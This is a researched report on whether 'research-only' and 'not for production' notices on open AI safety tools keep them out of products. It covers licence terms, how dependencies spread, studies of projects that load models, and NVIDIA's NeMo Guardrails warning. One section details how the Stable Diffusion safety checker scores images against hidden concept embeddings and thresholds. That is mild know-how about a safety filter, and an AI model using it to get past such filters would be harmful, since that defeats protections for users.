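# Whether research-only disclaimers stop downstream deployment of open AI safety tools

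## What do research-only disclaimers say, and whom do they bind?

Open AI safety tools are programs and models that anyone can download to detect, block or measure harmful AI behaviour or content. Technology companies, universities and individual programmers publish them, mostly free of charge. Many of these publishers attach a research-only disclaimer, which is a notice that the tool is for research, is experimental, or should not yet be run "in production", meaning in live service to real users.

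It is hard to establish whether research-only disclaimers keep safety tools out of products, because no study appears to have counted how often developers deploy a tool against its maker's advice. The evidence consists of documented cases, download figures, code searches, licence audits, and experience from ordinary software and medical diagnostics. The type of disclaimer also matters a great deal, because developers may legally ignore one that is only advice, but may have no right to use the tool at all if they ignore one that is a term of the licence.

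### The tools, and how developers get hold of them

Most open safety tools are filters. A guard model is a language model trained to judge text instead of writing it. Willison (2023) described Meta's Llama Guard, an early example, as a version of Llama 2 retrained to spot toxic content in another model's input or output. A guardrail library is code that a programmer wraps around a language model to check its inputs and outputs and block or change some of them. One such library is NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, it can check the user's message, documents that the application looks up, the course of the dialogue, the tools that the model calls and the final answer. The checks cover unsafe content, off-topic requests, personal data and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules.

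Prompt-injection scanners look only for inserted instructions meant to hijack a model, such as an order to ignore everything it read before. *Vigil*, one such scanner, checks each prompt using a database of known attacks, a set of pattern rules, and a small trained classifier. Images need their own classifiers, such as the one described in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, which identifies images unsuitable for viewing at work. Some tools only measure, such as NVIDIA's toolkit garak, which scans language models and applications for vulnerabilities. Wrappers such as Mozilla.ai's *any-guardrail* give programmers a single interface to many guard models, so that they can switch models by changing a name.

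Programmers usually build much of a product from packages, which are archive files of ready-made code with a version number. People publish and download packages through a service called a registry. Python's default registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI), which the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* describes as "open to all Python developers". The one-line command `pip install rebuff`, for instance, downloads and installs Rebuff, another prompt-injection detector. At the foot of the *Rebuff.ai* page, PyPI's operators explain that they distribute packages without auditing them and cannot guarantee the suitability of any of them.

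Besides code, a guard model needs its weights, the very large file of numbers that it learned in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Developers mostly download weights from Hugging Face, a registry for models. A model there may come with a model card, a document that Hugging Face's *Model Cards* asks publishers to fill with a description of the model, its intended uses and limits, its training and its test results. The card has a block of machine-readable data at the top and free text below. The licence, which gives others permission to copy and use the work, has a field in the data block, so the site can display it and visitors can filter models by it. Intended uses have no such field. Publishers can describe them in the free text, but they don't have to write any, since Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says that a model card is not required.

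A dependency is a package or model that other software needs in order to run. The sample output in Vigil's documentation shows its classifier step calling a model from another publisher, deepset, so Vigil depends on that model whenever the step is on. A company that builds Vigil into a customer-service chatbot depends on Vigil directly and on deepset's model transitively, meaning through another dependency, and perhaps nobody at the company has opened that model's card.

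### Three forms of disclaimer

A scope statement is a passage in a model card where the maker states which uses are intended and which are out of scope. Klyman's *Foundation Models Without Acceptable Use Policies* collects several from general-purpose models. The card of GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, has a typical one: "not intended for deployment as-is". Safety tools carry them too. The card of the image checker above names AI researchers as the main intended users, in a line taken from the parent model's card.

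Many scope statements allow deployment under certain conditions rather than limiting the model to research. EleutherAI rules out unsupervised human-facing use of GPT-NeoX-20B. Microsoft puts production use of its Phi-2 model out of scope if the developer has done no evaluation. The makers of MPT-30B ask for further training before deployment, and for guardrails and user consent before people interact with the model. A team that meets these conditions can deploy the model while following its maker's advice.

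A maturity warning describes how finished the software is. Vigil's author says the scanner is "in an alpha state", meaning an early test version, and asks readers to treat it as "experimental / for research purposes". Rebuff's makers write that it is "still a prototype" and cannot give complete protection. A finished version may never follow, although such warnings sound temporary. *protectai/rebuff*, an entry in Good First Issue's directory of open-source projects, dates the last change to Rebuff's code to August 2024. The prototype notice was still on PyPI in December 2026.

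A use restriction is a term of the licence itself that makes permission conditional on the kind of use. The team behind Stanford Alpaca, an early open chatbot, wrote that the model was "intended and licensed for research use only". The word "licensed" gives the phrase its legal force. Makers can also create such a licence with a public online generator. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 licences created with one such generator between March 2024 and May 2025. The generator offers three types of licence with rules on conduct, and users most often picked ResearchRAIL, which permits only research. So at least some makers seek out a binding rule.

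A research-only disclaimer is different from the "no warranty" clause found in nearly every open-source licence. In the Apache License 2.0, as reproduced in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (SPDX keeps standard copies of licence texts), section 7 provides the work "AS IS" and leaves the user solely responsible for judging whether it is appropriate. Section 8 excludes the contributors' liability for damages as far as the law allows. Makers attach the same words to software that banks have relied on for twenty years and to a student's weekend project, so a developer can't learn anything about a particular tool from the clause. The clause also doesn't discourage deployment, because its purpose is to settle who bears any loss afterwards.

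### Advice and permission

By default, copyright law forbids copying a program without the owner's permission. The legal effect of a disclaimer depends on how much permission the owner has already granted.

Deploying a safety tool released under the Apache licence breaks no term of that licence, even if the tool's README, its introductory file, is marked "not for production". In section 2, every contributor gives everyone a perpetual, worldwide and irrevocable licence to copy the work, build on it and pass it on. Section 4 sets conditions on redistribution, such as including a copy of the licence, marking changed files and keeping copyright notices. No condition restricts the purpose for which anyone runs the software. The licence is defined as sections 1 to 9, so a warning in the README is outside it and serves only as advice. Even the NOTICE file, which redistributors must include if there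 is one, is "for informational purposes only" and cannot modify the terms.

The MIT licence has the same effect. Some people offer software under "MIT, but only for noncommercial" purposes. In *MIT for Noncommercial is Broken*, Mitchell (2022), a licensing lawyer, replies that MIT lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction", and that a ban on commercial use is a restriction. MIT also lets recipients pass full permission on to others, so even if the first user knows about the extra rule, the next one may get the software without it.

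The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) bars open-source licences from restricting anyone's use of a program in a particular field, including business. A developer therefore cannot impose a binding research-only rule on a tool and still release it under an approved open-source licence.

Developers who routinely handle licences seem to read README lines the same way. Merkys (2023), in *Expat license and "free for academic users"*, asked the legal mailing list of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, about a scientific program under the Expat licence (another name for MIT) whose README described it as free to academic users. One participant read the line as only a statement of the expected audience. Another would treat the program as ordinary Expat software unless the line appeared in a section on licensing or otherwise claimed to be a licence. Merkys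 replied that it appeared under the heading "COPYRIGHT & CONTACT", and the thread ended there. Two participants stressed that they were not lawyers, so the exchange is evidence of how practitioners behave, not of what a court would hold. The grey area is a research-only rule written into the README in the language of a licence when the licence file is MIT or Apache, because the two contradict each other.

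A use restriction inside the licence works differently, and the leading American case involved software for model railways. According to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer*, a company put code from an open-source project into its commercial product without following the licence. The district court found the licence so broad that no copyright claim could arise. In 2008 the appeals court disagreed, because it held that the terms in question were conditions rather than covenants. As EFF, the digital-rights group, explained, a covenant is a promise that the user makes on accepting the licence, and breaking it is a matter for contract law. A condition is something the user must satisfy to have a licence at all, so copying the code without satisfying it is copyright infringement.

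Placement and wording therefore matter. *MIT License (modified for non-commercial use)* (Duan, Tezcan and colleagues, 2021) correctly places its ban on commercial use directly beneath "subject to the following conditions", but the phrase "without restriction" remains a few lines above.

Many projects pair a cautious notice with a permissive licence. For example, at version 0.12.0, NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* README had both an Apache badge and a warning against production use. The table lists other notices with their accompanying licences. Rebuff is the only safety tool in the table; the rest are general models.

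| Release | Maker's notice | Licence | Use that the licence rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuff | "still a prototype" | Apache 2.0 | none |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | "not intended for deployment as-is" | Apache 2.0 | none |
| Phi-2 | no production use without evaluation | MIT | none |
| MPT-30B | no deployment without further training | Apache 2.0 | none |
| MusicGen-Large | no downstream applications without further risk evaluation | CC-BY-NC 4.0 | commercial use |
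| Stanford Alpaca | for research use only | research-only licence | everything except research |

MusicGen, Meta's music generator, is unusual in that its notice asks for a risk evaluation while its licence prohibits commercial use. A charity could ignore the notice and skip the evaluation without breaching the licence, but a company that sold the result would breach it even after a careful evaluation.

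Permissive licences are also the usual choice. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had a permissive licence, mostly Apache, and 17.8% had a custom licence with rules on use. The permissive group includes the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, which make up 19.2% of the 500. Alibaba had published a usage policy for them, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy binds anybody, since American courts have been sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. McDuff and colleagues found similar shares among nearly 650,000 licensed models, with 61.5% under open-source licences and 12.1% under licences with rules on conduct. Both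 counts cover all kinds of models, so they are only a rough guide to safety tools.

Even a properly drafted restriction on model weights may be weak. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are probably not subject to copyright. If they are right, the maker has nothing to license, and a condition like the one that won the railway case would lose its basis in copyright. A contract claim might survive, but a contract binds only its parties, not someone who got the file from one of them. Henderson and Lemley also found that no model maker had yet gone to court over such terms, even though users of open image generators were openly violating the ban on non-consensual intimate images. American courts do accept copyright in source code, so a research-only term has a stronger legal basis on a guardrail library than on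 a guard model.

### What makers want from a disclaimer

Makers rarely explain why they add a notice, so readers have to infer their motives from the wording and from the makers' other publications. The obvious motive is to prevent harm. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners, uses the term "inappropriate deployments" for harm that comes from deploying immature systems or from misunderstanding how a system behaves. A notice might prevent such deployments or misunderstandings.

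Often, though, the developer seems to assume that people will deploy the tool, and wants only to set their expectations. Vigil's developer calls the scanner experimental and, on the same page, advises readers not to make it their only defence. That advice makes sense only for readers who plan to rely on it.

Protecting the maker's reputation is a more plausible reason for research-only disclaimers than limiting liability, because the licence usually disclaims liability already. A README warning adds little to the maker's protection against claims by users, and whether it has any effect under statutory duties is a separate question. François and colleagues regard reputational risk as a key motive for safety measures wherever regulation is unsettled, and a maker whose filter fails in public would want to be able to point to a warning.

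Disclaimers can also have a commercial motive. Vigil refers readers who want an "enterprise-ready" product to Robust Intelligence, its author's employer. NVIDIA's current documentation presents the NeMo Guardrails library as a tool for building and testing, and a separate packaged service as "production-ready".

Whether a disclaimer works depends on what it was meant to do. If a bank reads Vigil's warning, tests the scanner for a month, adds two other defences and then deploys it, the warning has succeeded if it was meant to tell users what they were getting, but failed if it was meant to keep the tool out of products.

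### What counts as deployment

Deployment here means use in a system that serves real users or makes real decisions. It doesn't include tests, demonstrations or research papers. A download alone doesn't count either, because it may come from a student or from an automated build that fetches the same package many times a day.

Some cases are borderline. An internal tool counts as deployment because employees who put questions to a company chatbot are real users, and a filter that wrongly blocks them or lets a leak through has real effects. A moderation queue with human reviewers also counts if the classifier picks which posts they see, because in practice the software alone decides the rest. If reviewers read every post and the score is only extra information, the case is weaker, but it still counts because the system serves real users and the score can sway a decision. A trial in which the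 filter runs silently on live traffic and engineers only log what it would have done is a test.

Measuring tools such as garak mostly fall outside the definition, since developers run them before release. One exception is when a company ships a product only if it passes the scan.

A team can deploy a model in this sense and still follow its disclaimer. For example, a hospital that runs GPT-NeoX-20B and has a staff member check each answer has deployed the model with the supervision EleutherAI asked for. Any count of deployments will therefore include some teams that did what the maker wanted.

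## How does a disclaimed component reach a product?

A developer can put a safety tool into a product without opening the page that carries its disclaimer. That page is usually a model card or a README, while the tool itself is code and weights that other programs fetch automatically. A developer who chooses a tool directly has probably looked at its page. If the tool is installed as a dependency of another package, the developer has little reason to visit the page, and if it is a default part of a larger system, the developer may not know it is there.

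The evidence comes from documentation, published code and two studies of open-source projects. It shows where the disclaimers appear, but it shows only indirectly who reads them.

### Importing a tool by hand

Detoxify, a toxicity classifier for online comments, is an example of the most direct route. It scores each comment separately for categories such as threats, obscenity and insults. Its makers work at Unitary, a company that tries to stop harmful content online. Hanu and Thewlis list three intended uses in *Detoxify*: research, fine-tuning (further training) on datasets that reflect real-world demographics, and helping human moderators flag harmful content faster.

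This scope statement allows some deployment. It covers a forum that uses Detoxify to move suspicious comments to the top of a moderator's queue, but not a chatbot that blocks messages based on the score without human review. Hanu and Thewlis explain in the same passage that they are cautious because the models tend to rate comments with swear words as toxic whatever their tone. A self-deprecating joke may therefore count as abuse, which could disadvantage minorities who are already vulnerable.

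On Detoxify's PyPI page, the intended-use sentence comes just before the first sample code, so a programmer who scrolls down to copy the code has to pass it. The sentence was still there after an update in October 2026, so it isn't left over from an abandoned early version. Once the package is installed, one line of code imports it and another returns the scores.

On Hugging Face, the page for one of Detoxify's models begins with ready-made loading code and lists the intended uses further down. Between the two, Hanu and the Unitary team warn that the models on Hugging Face currently give different results from the Detoxify library. A developer who copies the code and reads no further will miss both the warning and the intended uses, and will get a filter that behaves differently from the library's.

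A disclaimer is most likely to be read when a developer imports the tool directly, but that developer may not be the person who deploys it. For example, a programmer who knows that Detoxify is meant to assist moderators may try it in a prototype. A year later, a colleague who has seen the import line in the code but not the disclaimer may put the finished program on a public server.

### Weights and packages that arrive automatically

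The Detoxify package doesn't contain Detoxify's models. The installable file for version 0.5.4 is 12.7 kilobytes, far too small to hold a language model's weights. Hanu and Thewlis publish the weights separately, through the project's releases on GitHub (a code-sharing site) and through PyTorch Hub (a model registry). The programmer chooses a model by a one-word name, such as "original" or "multilingual".

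Fetching weights by name is also the normal way to use Hugging Face. The `from_pretrained` function takes a model's name, downloads the files and loads them into memory. It doesn't display the model card or ask the programmer to confirm anything. A registry setting called gating can make users log in, accept terms or wait for approval before downloading. Without gating, the first download may happen on a server without anyone present, and the model appears in the product's code only as a name.

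Code spreads in a similar way. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how programmers list the packages they need in a file, and a package manager installs them automatically. The package manager also installs any other packages those packages need, which are called transitive dependencies.

Hugging Face's *Diffusers*, a library for running image generators, lists projects that use it, including the image program InvokeAI, and counts more than 14,000 other repositories on GitHub. Someone who installs one of these programs can get Diffusers, and then the models it loads, without having chosen either.

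To find a disclaimer on a component that arrives this way, the deployer would have to open the page of every installed package. Even then, they would miss disclaimers on models whose weights the program downloads later, because the package list doesn't name them.

### From CLIP to the Stable Diffusion safety checker

A disclaimed component is hardest for a deployer to notice when it is included by default. One example starts with CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI developed in January 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the content. OpenAI trained the encoders together on captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The embedding of a parrot photo is therefore closer to the embedding of "a photo of a parrot" than to that of "a photo of a truck".

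OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, a widely used model, puts "any deployed use case" out of scope, "whether commercial or not". OpenAI explains that CLIP's performance varies with the categories a developer asks it to tell apart, so each task needs its own tests. OpenAI advises against even an image search in a closed environment unless the developer has tested CLIP thoroughly on a fixed set of categories. The page, like Detoxify's, has ready-made loading code above the notice.

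Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, has two parts that come from CLIP. According to Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, it processes the user's prompt with a "frozen" CLIP text encoder, meaning the generator's makers left OpenAI's weights unchanged. Any public service that runs the generator therefore deploys half of CLIP. The second part is the safety checker, a classifier for unsuitable images, whose model card names CLIP as the parent model.

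The checker works on finished images. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, explains the steps. Stable Diffusion first generates an image from the prompt. Before the user sees it, the checker computes the image's CLIP embedding and compares it with 17 stored embeddings, each of which represents an unwanted concept. The comparison uses cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 as the highest value. Each concept has its own threshold, and the code calculates:

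score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

If the score for any concept is above zero, the checker replaces the image with a black one. The adjustment is normally zero. A copy of the checker's code, *safety checker*, also has space for three "special care" embeddings, and the adjustment rises to 0.01 if the image comes too close to one of them. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.195 to a concept with a threshold of 0.200 has a score of −0.005 and passes. If the same image also triggers a special-care concept, its score is 0.005 and the checker replaces it.

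The 17 concepts are the kind of category set that OpenAI wanted developers to test, but deployers can hardly test them directly because the checker's makers published the embeddings without the words behind them. In natolambert's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a discussion of the passage about the checker on Stable Diffusion's model card, one participant quotes the explanation that the makers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, then asks for at least broad hints about what it detects besides nudity. The checker blocked an image of dolphins for Boykis, who could only guess why.

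The checker's model card has a weaker disclaimer than CLIP's. CompVis, one of the groups behind Stable Diffusion, repeats OpenAI's sentence about AI researchers as the main intended users but omits the one about deployed use. Under "Out-of-Scope Use", the card has an instruction to run the model with Diffusers rather than Transformers, another Hugging Face library, and a rule against deliberately creating hostile environments for people. The fields for the licence, test data, metrics and results all read "More information needed". A reader would learn whom OpenAI intended CLIP for, but not that OpenAI advised against any deployment or wanted specific tests first.

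OpenAI's scope statement may not cover the checker, because the statement is about CLIP and the checker is a model derived from it. But CompVis evidently thought part of the statement was relevant, since it copied that part. The statement applies more clearly to the frozen text encoder, which is OpenAI's own model in a deployed system.

### How Diffusers made the checker a default

Most developers did not need to read the checker's card, because Diffusers supplied the checker automatically. Hugging Face's documentation for the Stable Diffusion pipeline, the program that turns a prompt into an image, lists the checker among the standard components. The `requires_safety_checker` setting is on by default, and an older version of the *Diffusers documentation* gives the same default. *Turning off the model safety checker*, a passage from a Packt programming book, confirms that the pipeline checks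 its results by default.

Hugging Face told programmers using version 0.21 of the library to load Stable Diffusion 1.5 by name with one line of code, and explained that this command downloads all the components of the pipeline. The repository behind that name, Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, had a folder with the checker's weights, which took up 1.22 gigabytes in the standard format. Programmers who downloaded the generator this way therefore also got the checker, without having to type the checker's name or visit its page.

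A careful developer who looked for more information would have had trouble finding OpenAI's notice. Hugging Face's entry for the checker in the Diffusers documentation refers readers to "the model card" for potential harms. In BOINC AI's *Text-to-image*, an unofficial copy of the version 0.21 documentation, that link leads to the image generator's card, not to the checker's or CLIP's. The generator's card, copied in *stable diffusion v1 5*, gives the intended use as "with the Safety Checker in Diffusers", which sends the developer back to Diffusers.

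The two sets of advice also conflict. A team that follows the generator's card will deploy a filter built on CLIP, but OpenAI's card for CLIP rules out deployment. If the team removed the filter to comply with OpenAI's card, users might see more harmful images.

The warning developers did encounter was against switching the checker off. A post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a discussion on the forum of course provider fast.ai, describes a simpler way to disable the checker, available from version 0.5.1 of Diffusers. The poster asks readers to do this only for experiments and research, never in production services or public demos, and adds that it might breach the licence they had accepted.

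People who ran the pipeline could notice the checker when it blocked an image. In the code Boykis reproduces, the programmer gets a message that the pipeline detected potentially unsuitable content and returned a black image, with a suggestion to try another prompt or random seed. The message has no link to the checker's card or mention of its intended users.

The default applied only to particular pipelines, not to Diffusers as a whole. In *SDXL Safety Checker*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, users ask how to add a filter to SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. The answer is that the SDXL pipeline doesn't include the earlier checker, and it comes with code that loads the checker by name from CompVis' page. These users had to choose the checker themselves, so they had a better chance of seeing its card, though they could also copy the code straight from the thread. The PyPI page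 for Diffusers 0.43.0, from November 2026, still opens with an example that loads Stable Diffusion 1.5 and doesn't mention the checker, so a developer can't tell from that page alone whether a filter comes with the generator.

### Wrappers, mirrors and copies

A programmer who uses a guard model through a wrapper such as any-guardrail mainly needs the wrapper's documentation, and may never see the model's own disclaimer unless that documentation includes it.

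Libraries that include a disclaimed component don't always repeat its disclaimer. Bumblebee, a library for using well-known models in the Elixir programming language, includes a version of the Stable Diffusion safety checker. Its description of the checker is of a CLIP-based detector of unsafe images, designed mainly for Stable Diffusion's output, with no mention of researchers or deployment. The only reference in the description links to the image generator's model card, as did the link in the Diffusers documentation.

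A wrapper can also remove a condition that made the original use acceptable. For example, a guardrail library might call Detoxify and return only "pass" or "block". Hanu and Thewlis wanted the scores to help human moderators, but a developer using this library gets a decision no moderator has reviewed. To follow the scope statement, the developer would have to know that the library uses Detoxify, read Detoxify's card and build a review step that the wrapper doesn't require.

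The notice is more likely to survive in mirrors and copies, because the person who copies a model often copies its card too. Replicate, a company that runs models for paying customers, hosts one such copy, zsxkib's *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, which offers the CompVis checker for about 2.4 cents a run. The page shows the full card below the price, including the sentence about AI researchers. The notice didn't stop someone from turning the checker into a service that any application can call. The page also describes the model as open source, even though the licence field in the copied card is still blank.

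Other sites describe the checker in their own words. PromptLayer's third-party catalogue entry, *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, calls it "a crucial component in the Stable Diffusion pipeline" that helps keep generated content appropriate. A developer who reads only that description could reasonably conclude that the checker's makers want it used in products.

Models can also move. The older Diffusers documentation loads Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway's account, while the current PyPI page loads it from an account named after the model. A program that switches to the new name may keep much the same weights, but any notice now depends on what the new account's owner has put on the model card. If a developer copies the files onto a company server, later changes to the original card will not reach that copy.

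### What projects record about their models

A company that didn't read the disclaimer at the start could still catch it in a later review if it knew which models its software uses. Yasmin and colleagues studied how well open-source projects keep track of their models. They started with 28,575 GitHub repositories that load pre-trained models, kept the more popular ones, drew a random sample of 650, and studied the 401 that were working applications rather than tutorials or toolkits. They looked for the name of every model in each project's code, configuration files and README.

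In 236 of the 401 projects (59%), the models' names appeared only in the source code. Another 80 projects named some of their models elsewhere, and only 85 (21%) gave a complete list in their documentation or configuration files. Complete lists were less common in projects with several models (28 of 208) than in those with one (57 of 193). This matters for safety filters because a filter usually works alongside at least one other model, whose input or output it checks.

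A reviewer checking ordinary packages can start from the file that the package manager reads. Yasmin and colleagues note that models have no widely adopted equivalent, so the reviewer has to search the code for commands that load models. Sometimes the code doesn't contain the model's name, because the program reads it from a settings file or a command that the user types. The reviewer needs the name to look up the model card.

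Most projects also don't specify a model version. Only 47 of the 401 (12%) did, and only in code. For the rest, a model's maker could upload new weights under the same name, and the project would fetch them without any change to its own files. A new warning on the model card wouldn't change those files either, so nothing would prompt the developers to look at it.

These figures come from copies of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues collected in February 2024, and they cover models of every kind. Companies with compliance departments may keep better private records. But companies also build on open-source projects like these, and then have to work out for themselves which models they have inherited.

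### Why a model tends to stay

A developer is most likely to see a disclaimer when choosing a model. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) found that projects rarely replace their models, so developers have few such occasions.

In the summer of 2025, Banyongrakkul and colleagues searched GitHub for 355 code patterns that load a model, removed false matches, and kept active Python projects with regular releases. This left 323 repositories with 4,988 releases. They then compared the models in each release with those in the next. A model counted as added if it appeared for the first time or in more places than before, and as removed if it disappeared or appeared in fewer places. A swap of one model for another counted as a migration if the code or the developer's message confirmed it.

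The baseline was ordinary software libraries in the same projects. The counts of model changes and library changes both began with each project's first release that used a model, which reduced the data to 310 repositories and 2,814 transitions between releases. Models changed in 406 of these transitions and libraries in 1,073.

| Measure | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
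| Additions, as a share of changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals, as a share of changes | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Release lines with at least one removal | 8.2% | 35.5% |
| Growing release lines that only ever added | 41.2% | 12.2% |

A release line is a series of releases in one branch of a project. Some projects have more than one line because they maintain an old and a new version side by side.

The first row exaggerates the difference. Version updates made up 39% of library changes, but the model counts have no such category because a new version of a model under the same name leaves the list unchanged. The removal figures are better evidence. Of 451 release lines, 160 removed a library at some point, but only 37 removed a model and 23 replaced one in a migration. Even if no line did both, at most 60 of the 451 (13%) ever dropped or replaced a model, and some of the removals only reduced the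 number of places where the project used the model.

The observation period was short, averaging about seven releases per line, so developers may remove more models later. But Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that developers removed the libraries far more often than the models over the same releases.

Developers also added models more often as projects matured. The first sixth of a release line's life accounted for 8.0% of the models added, and the last sixth for 22.5%. The typical line that grew ended with twice as many models as it started with. The count includes models that developers added only to test their software, so some of this growth is unrelated to products. Of the 328 changes for which developers gave a reason, 107 were about gaps in testing or evaluation.

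This pattern means that an early choice of a disclaimed safety tool can last. A team might legitimately add a research classifier to a prototype, then keep it when the prototype becomes a public service. Deployment requires no new download or import, so the team has no reason to reread the model card. Teams generally add models and leave the old ones in place, but the study didn't look at safety tools separately, and a team might replace a filter sooner than other models if the filter blocks too many harmless messages.

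The reasons developers gave also suggest that model makers' rules seldom prompt a change. Banyongrakkul and colleagues sorted the reasons into 20 groups. The only group close to a disclaimer covers new usage policies and limits on access, and it accounts for 3 of the 328 explained changes. Developers explained fewer than a quarter of all their changes and rarely documented removals, so a few may have dropped a model because of a notice without recording why. In the example the study describes, a developer switched models to avoid a licence agreement and a download that required an account, which, unlike a sentence on a model card, are impossible to overlook.

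## Why do teams deploy a safety tool its maker calls unready, and does it do harm?

Developers can only decide to ignore a disclaimer they have seen, so a tool with a prominent warning helps show why teams deploy against advice. NVIDIA put the warning for its guardrail library, NeMo Guardrails, near the top of the README, above the installation command. From 2023 until at least October 2025, NVIDIA advised against running the library in production, but during the same period it named companies that were putting the library into their products.

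### The NeMo Guardrails warning, 2023 to 2026

NVIDIA released the library on 25 April 2023, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). In *Right on Track*, NVIDIA's announcement, Cohen told businesses that the release had all the code, examples and documentation they needed "to add safety to AI apps that generate text". Cohen acknowledged that good guardrails would take a lot more research, but didn't mention that the library was an early version.

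NVIDIA was more cautious in the documentation. Robust Intelligence's *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023), published five weeks after the launch, quotes NVIDIA's advice that the example guardrails were meant to show how to build guardrails and needed "customization and strengthening" before production use. Robust Intelligence sold a competing product, so it had an interest in stressing the library's limits. But it credited NVIDIA with careful disclaimers and noted that the press was presenting the library as protection for enterprises despite them.

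By version 0.5.0, NVIDIA had a general warning in the README: "We currently do not recommend deploying this alpha version in a production setting." NVIDIA explained that active development could cause instability and unexpected behaviour. The first beta, version 0.6.0, followed around December 2023. Later READMEs replace "alpha" with "beta" and leave the rest of the warning almost the same.

| Version | Date of the evidence | NVIDIA's advice on production use |
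|---|---|---|
| 0.1.0 | May 2023 | strengthen the example guardrails first |
| 0.5.0 | 2023 | not recommended for the alpha |
| 0.12.0 | March 2025 | not recommended for the beta |
| 0.17.0 | October 2025 | not recommended for the beta |
| 0.21.0 | May 2026 | built-in guardrails may or may not be suitable |

The explicit advice against deployment may be older than version 0.5.0, since Robust Intelligence was already describing disclaimers "about not being ready for production use" in May 2023.

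NVIDIA removed the warning from the README at some point between October 2025 and May 2026, a period in which it published four or five releases. The README for version 0.17.0 still had the warning, and the release list in GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* dates that version to 9 October 2025. A copy of the README from May 2026, when 0.21.0 was the latest version, no longer had it.

NVIDIA doesn't seem to have given a reason for removing the warning. Its *Release Notes* for versions 0.18.0 to 0.20.0 and its notes for 0.22.0 don't mention the warning or an end to the beta stage. The warning may have disappeared in a general rewrite, since NVIDIA restructured its documentation for version 0.20.0 and its notes for 0.21.0 list a "major documentation revamp". If so, the removal doesn't show that the library had passed some test of readiness. The library also hasn't reached version 1.0, which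 usually signals that a maker considers its software stable. pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* lists the latest version as 0.25.0, from 19 November 2026.

In the new README, NVIDIA leaves the decision to the developer. It warns that its ready-made guardrails may not suit every product, and asks developers to check with their own application team that the guardrails meet their industry's requirements. The same README still prohibits developers from using NVIDIA Build, a hosted service for trying out models, in production.

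### Did the named companies ignore the warning?

In January 2025 NVIDIA announced three new models for checking the inputs and outputs of AI systems. Channel Insider's *NVIDIA Announces NIM Microservices for NeMo Guardrails to Secure AI Agents* (2025) covered the announcement on 16 January. In it, NVIDIA named three companies that were using NeMo Guardrails:

- Amdocs, which makes software for telecoms companies, was integrating it into its AI platform.
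- Cerence AI was using it in voice assistants for cars.
- Lowe's, a home-improvement retailer, had recently deployed it in connection with tools that help shop staff answer customers' questions.

At least the last two look like deployment in the sense used here, because drivers and shop staff are real users. Yet the README still had the warning against production use on 25 March 2025, when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, collected a copy.

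The two facts don't necessarily conflict, because NVIDIA uses the name NeMo Guardrails for the free library, for a microservice that runs the library and comes with paid support, and for the whole collection, including the models it announced that January. A microservice is a packaged program that other software calls over a network. NVIDIA didn't specify in the announcement which of these the three companies used. A company that ran only the supported microservice did nothing that the library's README advised against.

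There are some hints that Lowe's used the library. Chandhu Nair of Lowe's referred to "recent deployments" in the announcement that introduced the three models, so Lowe's had probably been running something older, which could have been the library or the guardrails microservice. In a tutorial comparing the two, NVIDIA described the microservice as in early access, meaning that companies had to apply to try it. The tutorial is undated, so it doesn't show what was available when Lowe's deployed.

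Two other companies clearly offer the library itself. DataRobot, which sells a platform for building AI applications, lists it as an optional dependency of its moderation package, separately from an NVIDIA microservice. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains that the tool comes with OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for running AI in companies, and that customers don't need an NVIDIA subscription. These documents show that the library reaches commercial platforms without NVIDIA's paid service, but not that either company shipped it while the warning was up.

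The two versions also differ less than their labels suggest. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Microservice for Production* describes the microservice as "production-grade" but with the same capabilities as the library. Its advantages are high availability (it keeps running when a machine fails), central management of settings, and support from NVIDIA rather than volunteers. Configurations can be moved between the two, according to NVIDIA's current overview. With the same settings and models, the paid version should therefore block the same messages and make the same mistakes.

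A bank with its own engineers could reasonably decide to provide the missing reliability itself, which would also save money. VentureBeat's *Nvidia boosts agentic AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* reports that the licence covering NVIDIA's guardrail models costs $4,500 a year for each GPU, the type of chip that runs them. NVIDIA offers the guardrails microservice free, but only "for research, development, and testing".

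### Reasons for going ahead

None of the named companies discussed the warning in NVIDIA's announcement, and there seems to be no survey of why teams deploy tools against advice. The reasons below are inferences from what the makers published.

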